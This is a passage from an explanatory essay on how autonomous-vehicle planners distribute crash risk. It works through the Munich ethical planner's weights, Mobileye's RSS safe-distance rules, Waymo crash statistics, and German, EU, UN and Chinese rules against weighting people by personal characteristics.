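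They intend the car never to try to increase a responsible person's risk for its own sake, but the formula in their preprint doesn't quite ensure this. $J_B$ divides each risk by the number of road users and $J_R$ does not, so with three road users the two terms together multiply a person's risk by $w_B(\tfrac{1}{3} - r_i)$. If $r_i$ is above one third, this factor is negative, and the terms reward the car for endangering that person. Dividing $J_R$ by the number of road users as well would solve the problem. This sort of mistake is easier for a reader to find in a written formula than in a trained network.

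### Changing one weight

Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), illustrates the distribution of risk with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left endangers the car's passenger, and moving right endangers the cyclist. The following figures are invented, and the risks are in thousandths.

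| Person | Harm if hit | Collision probability, keeping left | Risk, keeping left | Collision probability, keeping right | Risk, keeping right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.3 | 5% | 15 | 1% | 3 |
| Truck driver | 0.1 | 5% | 5 | 1% | 1 |
| Cyclist | 0.8 | 1% | 8 | 2.5% | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **28** | | **24** |

This example assumes that both trajectories are valid, equally quick and equally comfortable, and that nobody is to blame. The worst possible harm is 0.8 on either path, so $J_M$ doesn't affect the choice. The choice then depends on the average risk, $J_B$, and the inequality, $J_E$. Keeping left gives $J_B = 28/3 \approx 9.3$ and $J_E = (10 + 7 + 3)/3 \approx 6.7$. Keeping right gives $J_B = 24/3 = 8$ and $J_E = (2 + 17 + 19)/3 \approx 12.7$.

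With $w_B = 1$ and $w_E = 0.1$, keeping left scores 10.0 and keeping right scores 9.3. The car chooses the lower score, so it moves towards the cyclist. If a programmer raises $w_E$ to 0.5, the scores become 12.7 and 14.3, and the car moves towards the truck. The switch happens when $w_E$ passes about 0.22, though no line of the code mentions cyclists or passengers. The cyclist's risk falls from 20 to 8, while the passenger's rises from 3 to 15. The total risk also rises, from 24 to 28, so in this case a more equal distribution means slightly more expected injury.

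### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some were recorded on real roads in the United States, Europe and China, and others were designed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight in this "ethical" planner. They then compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to the car and a standard one that ignored risk.

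Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, had lower values than the standard one for every group. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to other road users was clearly lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision harms them more.

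The planner was built to minimise these estimates, which come from its own harm and probability model, so an improvement is to be expected. The simulated accidents are a tougher test, and the result there was weaker. Total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

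They present the comparison with the selfish planner in charts. Wei and Wang (2023) give figures for each group in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*. They ran the Munich method and their own variant of it on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, but did not run a selfish planner. Harm is the sum of $H$ over all accidents.

| | Munich planner | Wei and Wang's variant |
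|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Harm to the automated car's side | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists among them | 3.11 | 3.45 |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |

The Munich planner thus failed to complete almost 30% of the scenarios, a poor rate even for a collection with many difficult scenes. To make the car's behaviour more ethical, Wei and Wang changed the prediction network and added a cost for high total risk. Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 11%, so whether they succeeded depends on which measure is used. They suspect that the weight on their new term caused the increase.

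The researchers also switched off the responsibility term in this test, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The results therefore contain no evidence about how that term behaves, though it is the one most likely to cause public argument.

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner's choice of principles. According to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles directly conflict in certain scenarios.

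The formulas support the second objection. In the example above, the risks are 15, 5 and 8. Another trajectory that raised the truck driver's risk from 5 to 8 and changed nothing else would benefit nobody. Yet with equal weights, as in the Munich test, its cost would be 15 instead of 16, because the gain in equality outweighs the added risk. Philosophers call this levelling down and usually count it against a principle of equality. Here it happens whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. A lower $w_E$ would prevent it, but whoever sets the weight has to know that the problem exists.

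### Protecting the worst-off, and steering by injury

Leben's 2017 algorithm gives the worst-off person the best available chance of survival, without using a weighted sum. The idea of putting the worst-off first comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Munich planner's $J_M$ also draws on this idea, but it is based on harm instead of survival and is only one of several terms.

Keeling's objection that a real car may not have these probabilities applies to every method in this section. Leben's rule has the further problem that it takes account only of the worst-off. Suppose that carrying on leaves one person with a 10% chance of survival and nine others with 99%, while swerving leaves all ten with 11%. Under the rule, the car would swerve, which raises the first person's chance of survival by one percentage point but increases the average number of deaths from about one to about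 nine.

Pickering and Burnham studied a narrower problem. Their simulated car is 10 metres from an unavoidable collision and can either continue into a rigid barrier or steer into a group of pedestrians, braking in both cases. The software estimates the danger to the occupants by using a simplified model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris to predict how far the front of the car will crumple in the barrier crash, with the danger growing once the damage reaches the cabin. It estimates the danger to the pedestrians from the speed of impact. It then places both results on a common five-level scale, with the levels weighted 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. It interpolates between levels and multiplies each result by the number of people at risk, and the car takes the path with the lower total.

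An empty car always hits the barrier. With two people on board, it steers into a lone pedestrian at every speed tested. Pickering and Burnham write that it chooses the barrier if there are two or more pedestrians, but at 16 m/s their tabulated cost is 26.8 for hitting two pedestrians and 38.0 for hitting the barrier, so their rule would hit the two pedestrians. The costs at each starting speed for two occupants and one pedestrian were:

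| Starting speed | Cost of hitting the barrier | Cost of hitting the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 m/s | 38.0 | 13.4 |
| 20 m/s | 390.2 | 238.2 |

With one occupant and one pedestrian, the costs are close, and the car steers into the pedestrian at 20 m/s. According to the paper's text, the car chooses the barrier at 16 m/s, but the tabulated costs are 16.0 for the barrier and 13.4 for the pedestrian, so under the stated rule it would hit the pedestrian at that speed too.

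Many people would reject the result with two occupants and one pedestrian. The car leaves its lane to hit a pedestrian who was not in its path, because there are more people inside the car than outside. This follows from counting everyone equally and ignoring the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A programmer could add a penalty for steering into someone who was otherwise safe, but would have to decide how large to make it. The jump from 36 to 576 is a similar decision. Pickering and Burnham chose a steep scale to make the car avoid severe collisions, and did not derive it from injury data.

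Some of the dilemmas also arise because the simulation limits the car's braking to 5 m/s². A car travelling at 12 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s², the figure used earlier for hard braking, stops in 9 metres and hits neither the barrier nor the pedestrian.

### Successors and road tests

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the automated car's point of view. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its software may have calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that. They also say that the planner leaves out differences in how badly a collision would injure each side. This second criticism seems too harsh, because the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values. Their point about what each road user can see is stronger.

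Their own planner calculates the risk to the car as the car estimates it, and the risk as each of the other road users would estimate it, given how well they can predict what the car will do. It can minimise either one or the average of the two. They simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a motorway. Compared with a planner that considered only the car, minimising the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the car that minimised only its own risk turned left ahead of the traffic, while the car that minimised the average waited.

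Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst result overall. It put the car in considerable danger and did not consistently make the others much safer than minimising the average did. This is evidence against the idea that a more self-sacrificing car must be safer for everyone else. But the other vehicles again followed fixed paths, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain each driver was about the car, because models that could estimate this are at an early stage.

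The Munich planner had been run in simulation, and in February 2023 TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) announced that the university would test it on the street with its research vehicle EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. There appears to be no published report of such a test. EDGAR has driven with other software. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a real-world test in which one program corrected another that was about to drive through a stop line, and the van stopped at the line for about five seconds. In November 2026, *AutoE2E* (2026) reported a preliminary result with a learned driving model that the EDGAR team had trained on about 27,000 samples of the vehicle's own data. Neither project tested the ethical cost function.

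Speed may be one obstacle. TUM stated that the algorithm chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. The instructions for the released code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, estimate about 48 hours for the 2,000 scenarios with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor, which is over 14 minutes of processing per scenario when added up across the ten processes. Some of that time goes to loading and recording data, and engineers can usually make research code much faster, but this version is too slow to drive a car in traffic.

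### What the weights rank, and who sets them

All these planners rank risks, and none contains a list of the kinds of people to hit first. A cyclist matters more than a truck driver in the Munich calculation mainly because the same collision would injure the cyclist more. A small change in the estimated probabilities changes the calculated costs only slightly.

However, weighting risks is not completely separate from weighting people. The Munich planner uses different harm curves for protected and unprotected road users, and its responsibility term discounts the risks of drivers as a group and of anyone who breaks a traffic rule. A programmer could go further by multiplying the risk of any group the sensors can recognise by an extra factor. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), which uses similar cost terms to train a driving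 model, treats all road users equally but notes that extra weights could give priority to vulnerable ones. The mathematics would also allow extra weight for children or the car's owner, but the Munich researchers left such factors out because they thought them wrong and, in many countries, unlawful.

Someone still has to choose the weights, and small differences can change the result. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores four ways of dealing with a cyclist ahead according to the interests of the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker. With equal weights, overtaking through a small gap scored highest and following cautiously scored lowest. Cautious following scored highest when the policymaker's interests had priority, and a third trajectory did when the cyclist's had priority. Where two trajectories scored almost equally, a minor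 shift in the weights could change the choice. In the Munich code, a user can switch from the ethical settings to the selfish ones by changing one word in the command that starts the program.

Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend particular weights or a value for the maximum acceptable risk. They wanted these to come from a social consensus, accepted that countries might differ, and called user choice an important requirement. In an experiment for his dissertation, Geisslinger then derived weights from participants' survey answers. Such answers may be a poor guide to what people would accept in their own cars. He cites research in which people agreed that a car should minimise overall risk but preferred one that put their own safety first. If manufacturers let each owner set the weights, many cars would probably behave much like the selfish planner he had used as the bad example.

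## The view that software distributes harm even without a rule

Anyone can read and change the weights in the Munich planner. On a third view, a manufacturer that dislikes such weights does not avoid the choice of whom to harm by leaving them out. Even if a car is designed only to avoid crashes, its ordinary driving, such as how much room it gives a cyclist, makes crashes more likely for some people and less likely for others, and its software still does something when it cannot avoid a collision.

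### Two programs that both save lives

Almost everyone agrees that autonomous cars should save lives. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) point out that Germany's ethics code for automated driving makes a reduction in harm a condition of licensing. They call a car built on this principle alone an "implicit ethical agent", a term from the philosopher James Moor. Its designers constrain it to avoid casualties but give it no way to compare one kind of harm with another. Bonnefon and colleagues describe such a car as "dumbfounded" when every trajectory is likely to hurt someone.

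In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) consider a car driving between a truck and a cyclist in ordinary traffic, a situation Geisslinger later used. Moving slightly towards either one changes the risk very little on any one trip, but a fleet repeats the move billions of times. They call the result the statistical trolley problem and illustrate it with invented numbers. Conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

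Both programs cut deaths from 100 to 20, so they score the same on a test based on total harm. Philip Koopman and William Widen want a stricter test, and their criteria for an acceptably safe vehicle include "mitigating risk transfer onto vulnerable populations" as well as lower overall risk. Program B might still pass, because it kills one fewer cyclist than human drivers do. Cyclists get almost none of the benefit, but a regulator who objected to that would need a view about how the improvement should be shared.

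### Ten centimetres over a billion miles

The size of such an effect is easy to work out from the crash rates. Suppose an update moves every car in a fleet from the centre of its lane to 10 centimetres left of centre, away from cyclists on the right and towards other vehicles on the left. Suppose also that injury crashes with cyclists then fall by 10% and those with vehicles on the left rise by 10%.

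| Injury crashes with | Per million miles, centred | Per million miles, 10 cm left | Per billion miles, centred | Per billion miles, 10 cm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 0.030 | 0.027 | 30 | 27 |
| Vehicles on the left | 0.040 | 0.044 | 40 | 44 |
| **Total** | **0.070** | **0.071** | **70** | **71** |

Over a billion miles, the update prevents three crashes with cyclists and causes four with other vehicles. Nobody could identify the three cyclists, and no log from the 71 crashes would contain a decision to hit a driver instead of a cyclist. Moving the cars back to the centre of the lane would also affect who gets hurt, because that position has its own crash rates.

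Krügel and Uhl showed each of 1,807 people in Germany one picture of an autonomous car between two other road users and asked where they would position it. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 small steps. The researchers told them that any collision would kill everyone involved, and that the middle position made a collision least likely. On average, participants still moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, by about the same amount whether or not they imagined themselves inside the autonomous car. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant in the same place. The difference was statistically significant when the car on the other side carried four or five people, but not when it carried one.

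Most of these shifts were only a few steps, but they mean that the participants cared about more than having the fewest collisions. The picture also showed them how each step changed the probability of each collision, which engineers usually don't know.

In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan makes the same point about how aggressively a car overtakes. The magazine's further claim that programming such behaviour requires an explicit, conscious choice is too strong, because a learned driving model can pick up its lane position from the human drivers in its training data without anyone having thought about cyclists. Krügel and Uhl write more carefully that cars distribute risk "either explicitly or implicitly".

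### Mobileye's rules for safe distances

The best-known attempt to write rules for safe driving without ranking anyone is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They accept, as Fraichard did, that no car can avoid every accident, and aim for a car that never causes one. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

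For the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one ahead. They assume that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car takes a short time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes more gently. The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}$$

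or zero if this comes out negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the least braking it will then apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 4 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

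If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$ and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, that no collisions occur, though only for motion along the lane.

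The guarantee depends on the value of $b_f$. Raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens the gap to about 45 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would be about 65 metres, which the Mobileye researchers consider too defensive for normal traffic. They want regulators to set such values. Whoever sets them decides how much danger the people in both cars will bear so that traffic can flow, even though the formula is the same for every driver.

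RSS also requires a minimum sideways gap, calculated in a similar way. Any position that leaves more than the minimum is equally acceptable, so a car can follow the rules and still be free to drive 10 centimetres further left or right.

### When the rules run out

The fifth rule covers cases where someone else has behaved badly. If another driver cuts in and a crash is coming, the car must take evasive action, but only if a "legal" manoeuvre exists. Such a manoeuvre must avoid the crash, assuming the other driver carries on as before, without breaching the distance rules towards anyone else. If there isn't one, the fifth rule doesn't require the car to do anything.

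The basic rules still apply, but they give no way to compare collisions, and in some cases they don't require the car to reduce the damage. When a van swerves in from the side, the car's basic duty is to avoid moving sideways towards it. Under the 2017 definitions, braking that would halve the speed of the impact without preventing it does not qualify as an evasive manoeuvre, so a car could follow the rules and still hit the van at full speed. A sensible manufacturer would add emergency braking, but that would be the manufacturer's own rule.

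The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, who worked with Ford on the ethics of automated driving, says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that RSS does not explicitly handle unavoidable collisions. The car "would nevertheless behave in some way", he says, whether someone designed that behaviour or it emerged from the other rules. He thinks companies can fairly say that they are not programming trolley problems, but that it is just as fair to ask them what the car would do in one.

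Gerdes's reply also shows that software unable to rank its options still sends commands to the brakes and steering. Those commands can determine who is hurt even when no programmer has specified who should be. If the fallback is to brake in lane, the car hits whoever is in front of it and spares whoever is alongside. If a programmer, thinking only of geometry, makes the planner take the trajectory that overlaps other objects least, the car would tend to hit cyclists, because a bicycle is narrower than a car.

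Basl and Behrends note that a system trained without data on unavoidable crashes will still do something in one, but nobody will have designed the training to produce that behaviour. An engineer can at least read a hand-written fallback to find out what it does.

### Whether a side effect is a choice

Most sceptics can accept all of this, because they objected to a car that selects a victim, which a lane position doesn't do. Roff complains that the trolley problem distracts people from design decisions that have moral consequences, and from how much influence humans have over what the car decides. A choice made for one situation also affects others, as in the dispute that Basl and Behrends imagine between two programmers. An engineer who moved the lane position to protect cyclists would also have to consider the effect on oncoming traffic, parked cars and passengers' comfort.

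Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez object to both camps. They agree that the most interesting disputes about these cars are political, but complain that the critics who turned from trolley cases to everyday traffic still treat their proposals as ethics. The example of Programs A and B gives them some support, because choosing between the programs is much like a council deciding whether to spend its road budget on crash barriers or cycle lanes. The council's decision affects who dies, but nobody would say that it had chosen a particular cyclist to kill.

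The comparison with a road budget is fair as long as nobody knows what the setting does. It is less fair once a manufacturer has measured the effect and kept the setting anyway. Even then, the manufacturer has accepted a pattern of injuries across thousands of strangers without instructing the car what to do when two particular people are in front of it. The statistical argument therefore shows that leaving out a rule doesn't make a car neutral, but it doesn't show that engineers could write a rule that worked.

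### Injury crashes by type of road user

Crash records now show how one real fleet distributes harm. Waymo compares its driverless cars' injury crashes up to June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
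| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| All others listed | 75 | 26 | −65% |

Every group is better off, but not equally. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would make up about 20% of the listed crashes with human drivers, compared with about 14% of Waymo's. Rear-end crashes make up 53% of Waymo's total, rather than 17%, because they have fallen much less than other types. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also found significant reductions for all three vulnerable groups and no significant increase in any type of crash.

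Independent work supports the uneven pattern for rear-end crashes. *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covered every American operator that files federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

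Jang finds no sign, in how driverless cars were moving when they were hit, that they have a habit of braking abruptly and so endangering the people behind them. In other types of crash, the driverless car had often stopped already. It was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. A stationary car distributes harm only through where and when it stopped, which is very different from choosing between two people.

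Some of the pattern comes from empty cars rather than from driving. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes, the share with an injury was 14% for empty driverless cars, 44% for occupied ones and 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in this share between driverless and human-driven cars.

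### From measuring the distribution to setting it

These records show how harm was distributed but not what produced that distribution. Waymo's table compares its software with human drivers, whereas the statistical trolley problem concerns two versions of the software that are both safer than human drivers. Fleets running Program A and Program B could both show reductions relative to human drivers throughout such a table. Waymo also pools the crashes from all its software releases, because dividing them up would leave too few in each group to analyse, so the table doesn't show the effect of any single update.

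The federal reports also omit how many people were injured at each level of severity, recording only the worst injury in each crash, so Waymo cannot use them to calculate how many people are injured per mile driven. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so even their crash rates cannot be calculated. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current data collection system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

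Better reports would help detect large effects, but small ones may still go undetected. In the lane-position example, the update reduced crashes with cyclists from 30 to 27 in a billion miles. Chance alone makes a count of 30 vary by five or six, so a manufacturer that looked only at its crash records could not tell whether the update had worked. To have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need two fleets, one with each setting, to drive about 24 billion miles each. That is roughly 90 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by June 2026.

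## The view that only a prohibition should be written into the software

A regulator that cannot measure how a fleet distributes harm can still restrict what the software takes into account. Germany in 2021 and the European Union in 2022 prohibited software that weighs people by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering someone. Neither law lists whom to hit first, and both leave most of the remaining decision to the manufacturer.

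### The German Ethics Commission

The idea comes largely from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on 20 rules.

Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. The Ethics Commission held that these depend too much on the specific situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, for anyone to standardise them clearly or program them in an "ethically unquestionable" way. This is weaker than claiming that nobody can write the code. The Commission's reasoning draws on German law, under which a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may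 decide afterwards, given the circumstances, that the driver was not culpable. The Commission did not think a programmer could readily turn such judgements into general instructions beforehand.

They also worried about who would make the decision. In their example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and the only way to spare them is to drive over the cliff. A human driver would choose whether to accept the risk of dying, but in an automated car a programmer would already have made that choice for the passenger. Even if the choice were correct, it would be someone else's. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with one member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

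Under Rule 9, software in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution) or offset victims against one another. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The Ethics Commission resolved the apparent contradiction between the permission and the ban on offsetting by looking at when the decision is made. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Those passengers would have been identifiable. A programmer writing code months before a crash does not know who will be in it, so at that point a rule that lowers everybody's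 risk is in the interest of everybody, including the people it later harms. The Commission's report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody could have identified in advance.

The argument requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which is hard to achieve. In the earlier example of two programs, Program A cut passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while Program B cut them by 99% and 5%. Program B plainly fails the requirement. Program A comes close if percentages are compared, but it saves 65 passengers and only 15 cyclists, and the Ethics Commission did not specify which comparison it meant. Software that always steered towards the smaller group would have a similar problem, because someone who usually cycles alone would gain less from it than someone who usually walks with friends.

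The members could not agree on one further case. If several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many will survive, it might be reasonable to require the action that kills the fewest people. They recommended more research. This gap is awkward for engineers because many unavoidable crashes fit that description.

They did endorse one ranking. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. They knew the rule could go wrong, for instance if the damage caused a road tanker to spill its oil or brought down a city's power grid. They adopted it anyway, because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

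### What German and EU law require

Germany turned part of this into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's edition of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires driverless cars operating in an approved area to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a matching clause among its requirements for emergencies. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking.

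| | German Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) | EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II |
|---|---|---|
| The software must | Avoid and reduce damage. If it cannot avoid damaging one thing or another, it must consider how important each is, with human life first. | Detect the risk of a collision, then brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to occupants and other road users. Human life has the highest priority. |
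| The software should | | Take the vulnerability of road users into account. |
| The software must not | Weight people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another. | Do the same, or place the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. |

Both texts omit the parts of rule 9 that forbid offsetting victims and address the number of people at risk. That number is not a personal characteristic, so the wording alone would allow a car to endanger one person instead of five. A German court might still object on constitutional grounds, and the Ethics Commission thought lawmakers should observe the 2006 judgment.

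The planners described earlier show how much room this leaves. The selfish planner that Geisslinger and colleagues used for comparison considers only the risk to its own car, so it would break the EU rule on people outside the vehicle. Pickering and Burnham's simulated car, which steers into a lone pedestrian to spare its two occupants, seems to comply with both laws because it uses no personal characteristics and counts the pedestrian the same as each occupant. It would probably break rule 9, though, because the people in the car create the danger and the pedestrian was not in its path.

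The EU text's clauses on vulnerability and personal characteristics may also conflict. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a programmer who took vulnerability into account might give the older person extra protection, which would be weighting by age. The clauses are compatible if "vulnerability" refers to how people are travelling, so that a cyclist counts as more vulnerable than someone in a car regardless of age, but the regulation does not define the word this way. However, it uses "should" for vulnerability and "shall not" for personal characteristics, which suggests that the ban prevails.

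The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 and left the ban as it was.

### United Nations and Chinese texts

At the United Nations, one group of negotiators has been preparing two sets of rules for automated driving. One is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the draft global regulation, a system that cannot avoid a collision must "aim to mitigate its severity", according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The draft sets no numerical standard for this.

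That clause is about making a given collision less severe, and it gives little help in choosing between two collisions. An engineer could read it as an instruction to choose whichever one does less damage. The car would then tend to hit the motorcyclist with the helmet, which is the result Goodall objected to. A ban on considering personal characteristics would not prevent this either, unless wearing a helmet counted as one.

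The version for countries with prior approval, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the text at its 22–26 June 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

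China's Ministry of Science and Technology adopted ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation Technology* (2025). *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that automated driving systems should put human life first, both inside and outside the vehicle. In an unavoidable accident, they should show a high respect for life and actively look for ways to minimise harm. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) adds that the guidelines propose different norms for different types of system. Minimising harm is a goal rather than a prohibition, and a programmer would have to decide what counts as harm before writing that goal into the software.

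### Why it is easier to withhold an input than to write a ranking

In the list of objects that many planners work from, an entry might contain a position, speed, length and width, and a type such as pedestrian or cyclist. The planner can calculate only with what is in the list. If the entries have no field for age, no weight in the cost function can refer to it. Let $x$ be everything the planner receives about a person and $a$ the person's age. The cost $J$ of a trajectory $\tau$ then satisfies

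$$J(\tau, x, a) = J(\tau, x) \quad \text{for every } a$$

so two people with identical entries always receive identical treatment. The engineer can establish this by reading the list of fields, without predicting a single crash.

A ranking that put children before adults would require far more programming than a prohibition. The perception programs would have to tell a child from an adult at a distance and within a fraction of a second. The planner would need a weight for children and a way to handle uncertain classifications, such as a 60% probability that a person is a child. If the classification were wrong, the car might steer into the person the rule was supposed to protect, a mistake it could not make if it never estimated age.

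Withholding an input also avoids the conflicts that Goodall found in Asimov's laws, which can forbid every action at once. A ban on using age rules out no trajectory, and it can't conflict with a ban on using sex because a programmer can leave out both. The car also doesn't have to detect a dilemma. The German and EU bans apply only when the danger to life is unavoidable, but a planner that never receives anyone's age always complies with them.

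However, such a ban doesn't select a trajectory. If a car must hit either a van or a cyclist, the software still needs another way to choose between them, such as a braking fallback or a sum of risks. A manufacturer can combine the ban with any such method, including the Munich planner, which already leaves out personal features. But no car could run on the ban alone, and the official texts also require the car to reduce damage and put life before property.

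The method works best when the software has a list from which a field can be removed. A learned driving model that turns camera images directly into trajectories has no such list, and the images still show a child's height, clothing and gait. The Ethics Commission partly anticipated this difficulty. Its rule 18 allows self-learning systems only if they do not undermine the other rules, but it does not specify how a manufacturer would check this.

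Even a planner limited to a list of input fields will receive some personal information. The EU regulation names wheelchair users among the road users that a system must detect and respond to appropriately. The label "wheelchair user" describes a way of travelling, like "cyclist", but usually also indicates a disability. A programmer might use it to predict how the person will move, which helps the car avoid them. The programmer could also use it to give wheelchair users a lower weight in the cost function, which would break the ban. An inspector would therefore have to check how the planner uses this label, not just which fields are on the list.

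### Characteristics the planner can infer from size and movement

Removing age from the list does not remove everything related to age. Children are shorter than adults, and older people walk more slowly on average. Some disabilities also affect a person's posture or where on the road they travel. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule that mentions no group still puts one at a particular disadvantage, and a planner can have that effect without anyone intending it.

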